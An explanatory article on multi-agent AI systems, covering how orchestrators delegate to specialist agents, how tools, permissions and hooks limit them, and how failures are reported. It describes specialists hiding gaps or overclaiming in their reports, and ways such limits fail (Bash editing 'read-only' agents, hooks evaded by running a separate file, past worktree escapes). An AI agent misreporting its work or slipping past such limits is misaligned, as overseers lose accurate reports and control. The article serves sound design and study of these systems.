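# Specialist AI agents and their orchestrators: limited capabilities, failure reports and the quality of the final output

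## What orchestrators and specialist agents are

An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task into parts, gives them to other agents and assembles the final output from what they send back. Those other agents are called specialist agents, or specialists. One may search the web, another run code, another analyse data or write. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work this way. Products usually call a specialist a subagent, and researchers also use executor or worker. The orchestrator is also called the main agent, lead agent or supervisor.

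In most of these systems, the orchestrator sees only a specialist's report of its work. If a specialist fails at something and its report leaves that out, the faulty result can end up in the final output as fact. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens and how much harm it does.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or run a program. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software, called the harness, and give it a list of tools, which are named operations such as searching the web or reading a file. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness carries out the operation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until an output contains no tool request, and that output is the answer. The programmer Simon Willison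 (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the two relevant files and gets their contents. It edits one of them and requests another test run, and the tests pass. Its fourth output is plain text saying that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. This is a claim about earlier work, and the test output that supports it appears earlier in the same transcript.

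A model's context is all the input available to it at a given moment, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and every request and result so far. It grows with each turn, up to a maximum size measured in tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). Willison writes in *Subagents* that the maximum is usually around a million tokens and that models often do better below 200,000. When the context is nearly full, Anthropic's harness replaces the older messages with a summary. Until then, if an agent working alone hits an error, the error message stays in the context of the same model that later writes the answer.

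### One delegation, step by step

For the orchestrator, a specialist is one more tool. The input is a task in plain language and the result is a piece of text. A typical delegation runs like this:

1. The orchestrator writes a task message.
2. The harness starts the specialist with a fresh context, which holds the specialist's own instructions, its tools and the task message. The user's conversation with the orchestrator is normally not in it.
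3. The specialist runs its own loop of tool calls and results until it produces a final text.
4. The harness passes that final text, the report, to the orchestrator as a tool result. The specialist's searches, errors and abandoned attempts stay behind.
5. The orchestrator delegates again or writes the final output.

Willison gives a real example in which he asked Claude Code to change the colours on a page of his blog that compares versions of a text. The orchestrator first sent a specialist to find the relevant code, with a task message that listed four things to look for, three directories to check and some search words. Seconds later, the specialist returned a report with file names and line numbers. Near the top it had written, "I found the complete implementation of the diff view for chapters". The report contained what the orchestrator needed, but the search that led the specialist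 to call the implementation "complete" had taken place in a separate context.

How much of the material a specialist reads but doesn't pass on to the orchestrator depends on the task. In an illustrative example from Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the orchestrator sends a task message of 120 tokens, and the specialist reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a report of 420 tokens, about one fifteenth the length of the files.

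Information can also be lost when an orchestrator passes a task to a specialist. Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that a task message should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The task message and the agreed form of the report make up the interface between the two agents. A well-designed interface does not help if the task is wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked orchestrators for the release years of books, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. One orchestrator asked its specialist about the Lord Huron song of the same name. The specialist answered 2015, which is the correct year for the song but does not answer the user's question.

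According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, specialists in Claude Code report to the orchestrator and cannot communicate with one another. A specialist may have specialists of its own, in which case it bases its report to the orchestrator on theirs.

### Why people divide the work

The main reason to use specialist agents is to keep bulky material out of the orchestrator's context. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes sessions that become less reliable as test logs and exploration notes bury the user's requirements. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds over 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, whereas a specialist that reads the history and returns only the essentials adds 50 to 100.

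Independent parts can also run in parallel, but it is unclear whether this saves time. OpenAI mentions time savings, while Anthropic describes the main gain as thoroughness and warns that such systems often take longer overall because they do much more computation.

Dividing the work also lets developers restrict each agent's tools. A specialist that reviews code can be allowed to read files but not change them. Agents with few tools pick the wrong one less often, and Anthropic says choosing becomes difficult at roughly twenty tools.

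Saving money is the weakest of the usual reasons for using specialist agents. A developer can give light work to a cheaper model, but every specialist needs its own instructions and does its own reading. Anthropic reports that systems with several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, but does not describe the tests behind that range. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, compared single agents with delegation on 166 office and research tasks, using eight models, and found that delegation generally raised the cost. With delegation, most of the open-source models got better results in fewer sequential steps, while the two closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, got worse results and needed more steps.

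So delegation helps in some settings, mostly because it keeps material out of the orchestrator's context. But a design that keeps out 6,000 tokens of file contents also keeps out the error messages, unless the specialist or the harness passes them on.

### An invented example: heat deaths over eleven years

The following case is invented, including the figures. A user wants a short report on heat deaths in a region from 2015 to 2025. The orchestrator delegates to four specialists in turn. A search agent looks for the yearly counts and saves them in a file, a code agent cleans the file, a data analysis agent fits a trend, and a writing agent drafts the text.

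The regional health agency publishes data for ordinary years in one table. It publishes separate reports for years with severe heatwaves, on a site that blocks automated visitors. The search agent therefore finds data for only eight of the eleven years.

| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat deaths | 110 | 120 | 115 | 210 | 125 | 130 | 120 | 260 | 135 | 140 | 290 |
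| In the search agent's file | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the search agent reports, "I collected the yearly figures and saved them," without mentioning that three of the eleven years are missing. The code agent tidies the eight rows and correctly reports that the file is clean. The data analysis agent fits a straight line to those rows by least squares and correctly reports a rise of 2.8 deaths a year. The writing agent then writes that heat deaths rose by about three a year between 2015 and 2025. A line fitted to all eleven years rises by 10.3 deaths a year, so the report's main finding is too low by a factor of more than three, although only the search agent made a mistake.

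At this point, the orchestrator's context contains a request for eleven years of figures and a statement that the figures are in the file, with nothing to contradict that statement. If the orchestrator opened the file and counted the rows, it could notice that three years are missing, but it wouldn't know why. The agency may never have published those years, the site may have refused access, or the search agent may have reached its step limit or stopped early. Each explanation calls for a different response, and only the search agent's context holds the evidence. The orchestrator also can't tell how much the gap matters. The trend would hardly have changed if the missing years had been ordinary ones.

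Stojanovska and colleagues observed a real case much like this one. Their orchestrator told a specialist to fetch economic growth figures from the World Bank's website, but the site's rules for automated visitors blocked the page. The specialist did not mention this in its answer, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

### Failures, partial results and disclosed gaps

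A failure is explicit if the report or the harness marks it as a failure, and silent if it reaches the next agent looking like a normal result. The search agent's failure in the example was silent. The agent could have made it explicit by reporting, "I could not open the pages for 2018, 2022 and 2025; the site refused access."

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between omissions and overclaims. Suppose an agent has collected figures for only some of the eleven years it was asked to cover. If it reports "I collected the yearly figures", that is an omission, because it neither mentions the gap nor claims that all the years are there. If it reports "I collected the figures for all eleven years", that is an overclaim, a statement that the agent's own record contradicts. Neither label requires a judgement about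 intent.

Silent failures can also happen without a careless model. Before a mid-2026 version of Claude Code, a specialist whose run ended on a server error or a usage limit could return the text of the error message as if it were its findings. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the harness now reports the failure or returns the unfinished text with a warning. A message can also lose content in transit. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed three required pieces of evidence from a message between two agents. The message was still well formed, and the agent assigned to verify it accepted it. Zhou and colleagues count a failure as silent only if the task then fails. The heat-deaths example uses the word more broadly, to include hidden gaps that do no damage.

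A partial result is work that covers only some of what the orchestrator asked for, in this example eight years out of eleven. The result is partial whether or not the specialist agent reports the missing years. If the agent does report them, the eight rows may still be usable.

A disclosed gap is a statement in the final output that tells the user what is missing, such as "We found no figures for 2018, 2022 or 2025, so this trend is based on eight years of data." An explicit failure makes this disclosure possible but doesn't guarantee it. The orchestrator may read the search agent's warning but leave it out of the task message for the writing agent, which has no other way to get it. Some designs have rules meant to prevent this. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), an orchestrator that reaches an execution limit returns the findings it can support and the gaps that remain.

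### What each kind of evidence can answer

Product documentation and published designs can show whether the search agent had any way to report the three years, and what its harness would do after a refusal. They describe intended behaviour but contain little about how often agents follow it. Theory, much of it older than language models, covers when a report of failure should change a decision and what an orchestrator loses without that report. Its conclusions depend on assumptions that real agents may not meet.

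Experiments measure the final output more directly. Some give the same tasks to a single agent and to an orchestrator with specialists. Stojanovska and colleagues used the same model and search tools in both arrangements, so their comparison measures how delegation affects accuracy. The comparison alone cannot show that missing failure reports caused a loss of accuracy, because the orchestrator also rewords the questions, as it did with the song. Fault injection isolates a particular failure. Experimenters cause it deliberately, for instance by deleting three years from a message, and compare the run with an undisturbed one. Zhou and colleagues did this over more than 29,000 runs. The method shows a failure's effects but not how often it occurs naturally, because the experimenters set its frequency.

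Researchers measure how often agents' reports contain omissions and overclaims by comparing the reports with records of the agents' work. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, then checked their final messages against the log of files they had opened. The resulting rates apply to those tasks and don't depend on how an orchestrator would have interpreted the reports. Other experiments vary the report, or the confidence it states, and observe how the orchestrator responds.

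Finally, logs from running systems record failures that nobody arranged. They show which kinds occur in practice and in what circumstances. But conditions vary from run to run, and when a bad output follows an incomplete report, the log alone seldom shows whether the omission was the cause.

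## How specialist agents' capabilities are limited

In the heat-deaths example, a website blocked the search agent. Developers impose many other limits when they set up a specialist. For instance, they may give it no tool for writing files, or stop it after thirty rounds of work. These limits prevent some kinds of damage, but they also restrict what a specialist can find out and check before it reports. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code documents them in detail, and OpenAI's Codex has similar limits with a few important differences.

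### The definition file

A developer defines a specialist for Claude Code in a text file with two parts. The harness reads the settings at the top, between two lines of dashes. The text below becomes the specialist's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before its task message. An invented file for the search agent could look like this:

```
---
name: heat-data-searcher
description: Finds official yearly counts of heat deaths
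tools: WebSearch, WebFetch, Read, Write
maxTurns: 30
---
Find the yearly counts for the region and years in the task message.
Save them in a file. Only use figures from public health agencies.
List every year you could not find.
```

Anthropic documents nineteen settings, of which only `name` and `description` are compulsory.

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Identify the specialist and help the orchestrator decide when to delegate to it |
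| `tools` | Allowlist: the specialist gets only these tools |
| `disallowedTools` | Denylist: the specialist loses these tools |
| `mcpServers` | Connects the specialist to outside services and their tools |
| `permissionMode` | Sets what happens when an action needs approval |
| `hooks` | Runs the developer's own scripts at set points, such as before a tool call |
| `maxTurns` | Stops the specialist after a number of turns (rounds of model output and tool calls) |
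| `model`, `effort` | Choose the model and how much reasoning it does |
| `isolation` | Gives the specialist its own copy of the project's files |
| `background` | Keeps the specialist running in the background while the main session continues |
| `omitClaudeMd` | Leaves the project's standing instructions out of the specialist's context |
| `skills` | Loads prepared instructions into the context at the start |
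| `memory` | Provides a directory of notes that lasts between runs, and enables the Read, Write and Edit tools |
| `autoCompactWindow` | Makes the harness summarise older messages sooner |
| `initialPrompt`, `color`, `experimental` | Set a first message, a display colour and a caching option; none of them limits the specialist |

### Which tools a specialist gets

Without a `tools` setting, a specialist gets nearly everything the main session has. Claude Code works out the exact set in steps:

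1. It starts with the tools of the main session.
2. It removes a few that specialists never get, including AskUserQuestion, the tool for putting a question to the user.
3. If the specialist runs in the background, which is the default, it removes most of the less common built-in tools.
4. It removes everything in `disallowedTools`.
5. If there is a `tools` list, it keeps only the tools on that list.

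A specialist agent can start without one of its listed tools and without any error. For example, if a background specialist's list includes CronCreate, the specialist starts without it, and no message appears as long as at least one other tool on the list remains.

Until version 2.1.208, Claude Code started a specialist even if its tool list contained only misspelled names. The specialist then had no tools and, according to Anthropic's guide to error messages, could return an empty or confusing result. The orchestrator received this text where it would normally get findings. Claude Code now usually refuses to start such a specialist and sends the orchestrator an error that lists the faulty entries. The error groups them into names that match no tool, such as `Grpe` for `Grep`, real tools that specialists can't have, and valid names that match nothing in the current session.

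This makes the failure explicit before the specialist does any work, but the check has gaps. A specialist with an empty list still starts without tools, and the refusal applies only if every entry fails. If the file above listed `WebSerch` by mistake, the search agent would start with its other three tools and could open web pages but not search for them.

A misspelled setting name removes a limit instead of a tool. Claude Code ignores settings it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so `maxturns: 30` sets no turn limit.

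### Read-only specialists and the database reader

Explore, Claude Code's built-in specialist for searching a project's code, has read-only tools. The harness denies it Write and Edit, the tools for creating and changing files. To save time and money, it also starts without the project's standing instructions. The orchestrator chooses whether the search is quick, medium or very thorough. A report that something doesn't exist is therefore weaker evidence after a quick search than after a very thorough one.

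A specialist agent with Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, can change files even if its Write and Edit tools are removed, so it is not read-only. In July 2026, Anthropic's manual described an example code reviewer with Bash as read-only, although its prompt had no instruction to leave files unchanged. Anthropic has since changed the description and now warns that the reviewer can change files through Bash.

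A developer who wants to allow some shell commands and block others can use a hook. Anthropic's example is a specialist called db-reader, which may read a database but not change it. Its only tool is Bash, and each command goes through a check:

1. The model requests a command, and the harness passes it to the developer's script before running it.
2. The script searches the command for words that change data, such as INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP.
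3. If it finds one, it returns an error code, and the harness blocks the command.
4. The specialist receives the reason: "Blocked: Only SELECT queries are allowed". (SELECT is the database command for reading.)

The script only matches words in the command, so it would block a harmless search for rows with the status "delete". It would also allow a command that runs a separate file of database instructions, even if that file contained a DELETE.

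### Permission modes

Some actions need approval even when the specialist has the right tool. In the default mode, Claude Code asks the user. In `acceptEdits` mode, it approves file edits and common file commands within the working directories, and in `dontAsk` mode, it denies any action that would require asking. In `plan` mode, the specialist can explore but not make changes. In `auto` mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews commands. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips the approval questions.

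If the main Claude Code session is in `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions` mode, the specialist runs in that mode too, regardless of the permission mode set in its own file. A specialist that a developer set to `plan` can then edit files if it has the tools, so the permission mode alone doesn't guarantee read-only access.

### Files, context, spending and delegation

With `isolation: worktree`, a specialist works on a temporary copy of the project, and commands that would run in the original folder fail. The copy normally starts from the project's default branch, which may lack the changes that the orchestrator is working on. A specialist could then test the older code and correctly report that all tests pass, while the orchestrator mistakenly assumes that the new code was tested.

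A specialist is also limited because it usually starts without the orchestrator's conversation history. It usually gets the project's standing instructions, but according to Anthropic's guide for developers, it gets file paths, error messages and earlier decisions only if the orchestrator includes them in the task message. Claude Code also offers forks, specialists that start with a copy of the whole conversation and so don't depend on the task message for background. The orchestrator still gets only a fork's final result.

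None of the nineteen settings caps a specialist's spending, but developers can limit cost indirectly with a turn limit, a cheaper model or less reasoning. A specialist's requests count towards the same usage allowance as the main session's, so a long run can use up the allowance the orchestrator needs.

Specialists can delegate to other specialists, by default down to three layers below the main session. At the lowest layer, the harness withholds the delegation tool, so the specialist has to do the work itself. Up to 20 specialists can run at once. If the orchestrator tries to start another, it gets an error with an instruction not to retry. A session has no limit on the total number of specialists.

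### How Codex differs

OpenAI made specialists generally available in Codex in March 2026, and Willison, in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, called them very similar to Claude Code's. As in Claude Code, developers write a file with settings and instructions for each specialist. The main difference is that they make a Codex specialist read-only through `sandbox_mode`, a setting for the sandbox, the restricted environment where Codex runs an agent's commands. A read-only sandbox therefore also blocks changes made through the shell, whereas a Claude Code tool list that includes Bash allows them.

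In OpenAI's Codex, as in Claude Code, the user's choices in the main session can override a specialist's file. If the user has switched off approvals with the `--yolo` option, Codex also switches them off for new specialists, even if their files set stricter rules.

OpenAI's example configuration allows six open agents at a time and one layer of specialists below the main session. *Codex CLI Custom Agent Definitions* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party guide, lists the same numbers as the defaults. It also gives a default time limit of 1,800 seconds for each worker in a batch job, in which Codex starts workers from a table of tasks.

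### Typical limits for four specialists

The table applies these limits to the four specialists in the heat-deaths example. Anthropic recommends Bash, Read and Grep for a specialist that runs tests, and its example data scientist has Bash, Read and Write. The lists for the search and writing agents are illustrative.

| Specialist | Typical tools | What it can't do | What it can't check in the example |
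|---|---|---|---|
| Search | WebSearch, WebFetch, Read, Write | Run a program, for instance to process a large table | What the blocked pages contain |
| Code execution | Bash, Read, Grep | Search the web | Whether the agency published figures for the missing years |
| Data analysis | Bash, Read, Write, and a hook that blocks changes to databases | Change a database or search the web | Why the years are missing |
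| Writing | Read, Write | Run a program or open a web page | Whether the trend is right, since it can't rerun the calculation |

Some of these limits are weaker than they look if an agent can use Bash. A shell command can fetch a web page from a known address, so the code execution agent is cut off from the web only if a sandbox also blocks its network access.

The code execution, data analysis and writing agents could all open the file and notice that it has eight rows instead of eleven, but none of them has a search tool to look for the missing years. Narrow tool lists reduce the harm a specialist can do, but they also make the specialist more dependent on what earlier specialists reported. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes the final output better or worse.

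### What happens at a limit

When Claude Code refuses a tool call, the specialist usually receives an error as the result and continues working. If the specialist requests a tool it doesn't have, the error may include the reason or the name of another tool to use. Anthropic has worded some errors to prevent specific misunderstandings, such as mistaking a failed file search for a search with no matches.

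Before WebFetch opens a page, it checks the site against a list of unsafe domains. If too many requests have overloaded this check, WebFetch doesn't open the page and returns an error with an instruction to continue without it and retry at most once. The error appears in the specialist's context, but the orchestrator learns of it only if the specialist mentions it in its report. In Codex, however, if an action needs approval and there is no way to ask for it, the action fails and the harness passes the error to the orchestrator's side.

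A specialist stops when it reaches its turn limit, even if its work is unfinished. Since version 2.1.246, Claude Code has marked the returned text as partial, and the orchestrator can resume the specialist where it left off.

A specialist can ask the user for permission, but only a fork can ask the user what a task means. When a background specialist needs approval, the request appears in the main session with the specialist's name, and the user can deny that one action without stopping the run. Before version 2.1.186, the harness automatically denied actions that needed approval. The wording of a task may also be unclear. "Heat deaths", for example, could mean deaths that doctors attributed to heat or a statistical estimate of extra deaths during hot weather. The search agent would have to choose one meaning or return the question in its report.

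### Enforced and requested limits

The harness enforces some limits, while others are only requests in the prompt. In the search agent's file, the harness enforces `tools` and `maxTurns`, so if the model tries to use Bash, the call fails. The instruction to use only figures from public health agencies is a request, and no software stops the model from taking a number from a newspaper. The instruction to list every missing year is also a request, though following it could have prevented the error in the final report. None of the nineteen settings specifies what a report must contain.

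Developers often combine limits enforced by the harness with instructions that the harness doesn't enforce. OpenAI's example explorer runs in a read-only sandbox and is also instructed to "Stay in exploration mode". The prompt for Anthropic's database reader asks the model to decline any request to change data, and Anthropic describes the hook as a backstop in case the model tries anyway. Auto mode is harder to categorize because the harness enforces the classifier's decisions, but the classifier is itself a model and can misjudge a command.

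Enforcement also depends on correct setup. On macOS and Linux, if the developer forgets to make a hook script executable, the hook fails and blocks nothing. Claude Code skips the hooks in a project's specialist files until the user has marked the folder as trusted, but it runs the specialists anyway. It ignores the `hooks` and `permissionMode` settings for specialists that come from plugins.

Documentation describes what a system is built to do, but not how often it works. Anthropic's version notes list some past cases where limits on specialists were not enforced. Before version 2.1.203, a specialist with its own copy of a project could run a command in the original folder if its copy had disappeared. Until version 2.1.217, it could also change the original through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The notes don't include the number of runs affected, and the manuals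 have no figures for how often specialists ignore an instruction such as "List every year you could not find."

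## What a specialist can report back

A specialist's report is usually free text, but the software that delivers it often adds a status such as "completed" or "failed". Public standards define some of these statuses and influence whether an error reaches the model or only the program that runs it. The main standards for tools and for agents cover crashes and refusals, but neither has a status for partly finished work.

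Developers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1980, Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, in which one program announced a task, others bid for it, and the winner sent back interim and final reports. Around 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined one message for refusing a task and another for reporting that an attempt had failed. Both messages included a reason.

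### Errors the model sees

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a public standard for connecting models to tools. The harness sends a request to a server, the program that provides the tool, and the server returns a result. Developers can also put a specialist behind a server, and the orchestrator then receives the specialist's report as a tool result. The July 2026 version of the standard has two kinds of error (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

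A protocol error means the request was malformed, it named a tool that doesn't exist, or the server failed. A tool execution error means the tool received the request but couldn't do the job, for instance because an outside service was down. The server returns a tool execution error as an ordinary result, with the `isError` field set to true and a plain-text explanation. In one example, a travel tool rejects a date, explains that it "must be in the future" and gives today's date.

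Harnesses should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its request. Passing on protocol errors is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide to the standard's TypeScript library, describes a stricter separation in which the model never sees a protocol error. In the guide's example of a tool error, a model asks a note-reading tool for a note called "drafts", which doesn't exist. The error text names the only existing note, "welcome", so the model can try again with that name. If the text had been just "not found", the model would have had to guess.

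An earlier change to the standard had moved all errors about invalid arguments into the category that models normally see. Model Context Protocol gives an example of the old rule in which a model tries to book a flight for a past date and the server returns a protocol error. The model could have fixed the date, but the harness wasn't required to show it the error.

In this standard, the result type `complete` means only that the exchange is over, so the rejected travel date has that type too. The alternative, `input_required`, means that the server needs something else, such as a username, before it can finish. The harness then collects the answer and sends the request again. A program that checked only for `complete` would count the rejected date as a success.

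Developers can also attach an output schema to a tool, a machine-readable description of the fields a result must have. A schema for the search agent could require a list called `missing_years`. The server must then supply the list, and the harness should check that it is there. But the check covers only the form of the report, and a specialist that overlooks the gap can return an empty list. The message from which Zhou and colleagues deleted evidence was also well formed. The requirement is still useful because an empty list is a definite claim that no years are missing, which other software can check against the file. The TypeScript library skips the schema check for results marked as errors, so a search agent that reported its whole run as an error would not have to supply the list.

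### The nine states of an Agent2Agent task

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for delegating work to another agent, which a different company may run. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It sees a description of the other agent, the results and messages that agent sends, and the state of the task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine task states. The examples in the table are invented.

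| State | Meaning | Example with the search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | It hasn't started searching |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | It is reading the agency's table |
| Input required | The agent needs more input from the user | It needs to know which definition of "heat deaths" to use |
| Auth required | The agent needs someone to log in or authorise access | The agency's site asks for an account |
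| Completed | The task finished successfully | It has found all eleven years |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Its server crashed |
| Canceled | Someone stopped the task early | The user no longer needs the figures |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task, at the start or later | It has no access to data for this region |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | |

Completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final. Input required and auth required are pauses, after which the work can continue.

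A search agent that has found figures for only eight of eleven years doesn't fit any of the final states well. "Completed" hides the gap from a program that reads only the state, while "failed" may lead that program to discard eight good figures. The agent could choose "input required" and ask the user to download the three blocked reports, which keeps the task open. Once a task is in a final state, sending it a message produces an error, so a follow-up question about the missing years would need a new task. A2A lets the agent attach a message to the state and extra data to the results, but the standard has no field for coverage, so the developers on both sides have to invent one.

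The state also depends on the code that sets it. Ghumare reproduces a short sample in which a program runs an agent, sends whatever text it returns as the result without checking it, and then sets the state to "completed" with the message "Done!". If the agent had returned "I could not open the site", the task would still count as completed. Developers can add a check, but an orchestrator can't determine from a "completed" state whether an unfamiliar agent has one. Agents may also answer small requests with a plain message, which has no task and therefore no state.

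Products can simplify the states further. *Task lifecycle*, documentation from the healthcare AI company Corti, describes two ways to connect to the company's agents, one of which shows both "rejected" and "auth required" as "failed". An orchestrator that receives only this state can't distinguish a problem that a login would solve from a refusal or a crash.

### Exceptions in OpenAI's Agents SDK

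OpenAI's Agents SDK is a code library for building agents. It signals many failures with exceptions, which are hard to overlook because they stop any program that doesn't handle them. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the library raises an exception when an agent exceeds its turn limit, when a model produces malformed output, or when a check blocks the input or the final answer. It can also raise one when a tool takes too long, if the developer has chosen that behaviour.

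Developers can have the program return a message of their own instead of raising an exception when an agent reaches its turn limit. In OpenAI's example, an agent has three turns to analyse a long transcript. If it runs out, the program puts "I couldn't finish within the turn limit" and a request to narrow the task in `final_output`, the field that normally holds the agent's answer. A careful reader would understand that the agent hadn't finished, but a program that checks only whether the field contains text would accept the message as a result.

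The library treats a model's output as final if it is text of the required type and contains no tool call. An agent that gives up after one blocked page meets this condition, so its run ends without raising an exception.

### How Claude Code's notices changed

Claude Code's handling of interrupted specialists improved in several steps during 2026. Since version 2.1.199, when a run ends with an error message, the orchestrator no longer receives that message as if it were a finding. According to Anthropic, what it receives instead depends on how the specialist was running.

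If an API error cuts off a specialist while the orchestrator is waiting for it, the orchestrator receives any text the specialist has already written, with a note that the task is unfinished. If the specialist has only made tool calls, the orchestrator receives the error "Agent terminated early due to an API error", followed by the cause. In this second case, version 2.1.199 still returned a partial result containing only the note, and version 2.1.200 began reporting a failure instead. If the specialist is running in the background, the harness marks the run as failed and sends the orchestrator the error and the specialist's last output.

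Suppose the search agent had written "The agency's table covers eight of the eleven years" just before it reached a usage limit. The orchestrator would now get this sentence and the warning. Once the limit had reset, the orchestrator could resume the search agent, which would still have its earlier searches in its context. The orchestrator can't resume Explore, the built-in specialist for searching code, because the harness doesn't give it the ID it would need, so it would have to start a new search.

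Before version 2.1.211, the orchestrator also sometimes reported results for a background specialist that hadn't finished. A better report format could not have prevented this, because there was no final report yet. The orchestrator now waits for the harness to deliver the specialist's results in a completion notice. If the user asks about progress before then, it replies that the specialist is still running. Anthropic doesn't say how often this mistake happened.

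All these notices concern runs that an error interrupted or that were still in progress. The search agent in the heat-deaths example finished normally but left out three years, so none of these notices would have appeared.

### What the harness can and can't detect

Other frameworks also separate software failures from problems that an agent notices. Symbolica, an AI company, calls network problems, timeouts and similar platform failures "operational errors". "Agent errors" are exceptions that an agent raises deliberately, for instance because it considers the task impossible or contradictory, or its tools don't work as expected. *Agent error handling*, the guide to Google's Genkit framework, sorts failures by when they happen. The framework can reject a request before the agent starts, a turn can fail midway, or a tool can report a problem that the model can handle.

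Applied to a search agent, the division looks like this:

| Failure | What the harness can detect | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or crash | The run ended on an error | How much of the unfinished work is usable |
| Turn or time limit | The specialist reached the limit | What remained to be done |
| Invalid format | The report lacks a required field | Whether the other fields are right |
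| Blocked page | A web request returned an error | Whether the page mattered, or whether another source replaced it |
| Unread file | The log contains no request to open the file | Whether the task required the file |
| Doubtful match | Nothing unusual | Whether the figures cover the region or only its largest city |
| Thin evidence | Nothing unusual | Whether a figure rests on a single newspaper article |

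Only the specialist can report the last two, because every tool call succeeded and the doubt is about what the text means. The harness has a record of blocked pages and unread files, but interpreting it requires knowing what the task needed. Smyth and colleagues could detect unread files because they had chosen the files themselves.

Developers can let the harness detect some failures by turning a requirement into a test. Claude Code can run a developer's script whenever a specialist stops. For the heat-deaths task, this script could compare the number of rows in the file with the number of years requested, and would find eight rows instead of eleven. An instruction such as "use reliable figures" is much harder to turn into a script.

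The harness can also report a failure when none has happened. By default, a request to an A2A agent stays open until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare warns that this suits a five-second answer but not a twenty-minute research job, because the connection may time out before the job is done. The orchestrator's side would then record a timeout while the specialist was still working. If the orchestrator started the job again, two specialists would be doing the same search.

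### Three reports on the same search

The three reports below are invented, and they all describe the same work. The search agent has saved figures for eight years, and the site with the other three years has refused access. In the first version, the specialist returns the last error it received as its report:

```
Access denied. This resource is restricted.
```

Nothing marks this text as an error message, so the orchestrator could mistake it for a finding about the agency and tell the writing agent that the agency keeps its figures on heat deaths confidential. In fact, the site blocks only automated visitors. The text also doesn't mention the file, so an orchestrator that recognises the error may still repeat the whole search and lose eight usable figures.

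The second version is shorter:

```
Done.
```

This gives the orchestrator no reason to stop. It can pass the file to the code agent, or it can check the file first and find that three years are missing. In Claude Code, it could then resume the search agent to find out why, as the refusals are still in that agent's context. This requires another exchange, and it happens only if the orchestrator checks the file.

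The third version is a structured partial report:

```
status: partial
coverage: 8 of 11 years
missing: 2018, 2022, 2025
evidence: yearly table on the regional health agency's site;
  figures saved in heat_deaths.csv
attempts: opened the table; requested each of the three
  missing reports twice
cause: the site with these reports refuses automated visitors
warning: all three are years with severe heatwaves, so a trend
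  from the other eight years may be too low
next options:
  - ask the user to download the three reports
  - look for the same figures in national statistics
  - continue with eight years and disclose the gap
```

Each part of this report helps with a different decision. The coverage shows the orchestrator which eight figures it can use and which three it still needs. The attempts and the cause show that a third request to the same site would probably fail too. The evidence lets the orchestrator or the user check the eight figures against the agency's table.

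The warning has the largest effect on the final output, because it shows that the missing years are the ones with severe heatwaves. If the user downloads the three reports, the data analysis agent can fit the line to all eleven years and find the true rise of 10.3 deaths a year. If the user can't download them, the writing agent can still make the narrower but correct claim that heat deaths in years without severe heatwaves rose by about three a year, and add that the figures for 2018, 2022 and 2025 were not available.

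This works only if the orchestrator includes the warning in the writing agent's task message. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck. In its code review example, one specialist finds a login flaw that also affects another specialist's analysis. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on, and important details are often lost after several such steps. Separate fields reduce this risk somewhat, because ordinary software can copy the list of missing years into every later task message even if the orchestrator doesn't mention it.

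A structured report also has drawbacks. It takes up more of the orchestrator's context than "Done", and the specialist may fill in the fields wrongly. If the search agent had misunderstood the task, it could write "8 of 8 years", and the tidy format might make the mistake more convincing. Only experiments can show whether orchestrators use the extra detail well.

### Should code or a model act on the status?

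In Claude Code, the orchestrator is a model that decides whether to retry a failed specialist, resume it or continue without it. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that ordinary code should make such decisions. They distinguish steps that must happen exactly as specified, such as repeating an action eleven times or retrying after an error, from steps that need judgement, such as summarising a page. A programming language guarantees the first kind, whereas a model samples each decision from a probability distribution and could get it wrong, so the risk of an error grows over a long task.

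If a model makes the right decision 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets through fifty decisions without a mistake in only about 60% of runs (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 99.9%, the figure is about 95%. A better model helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a run without mistakes. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes every mistake is final, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct one.

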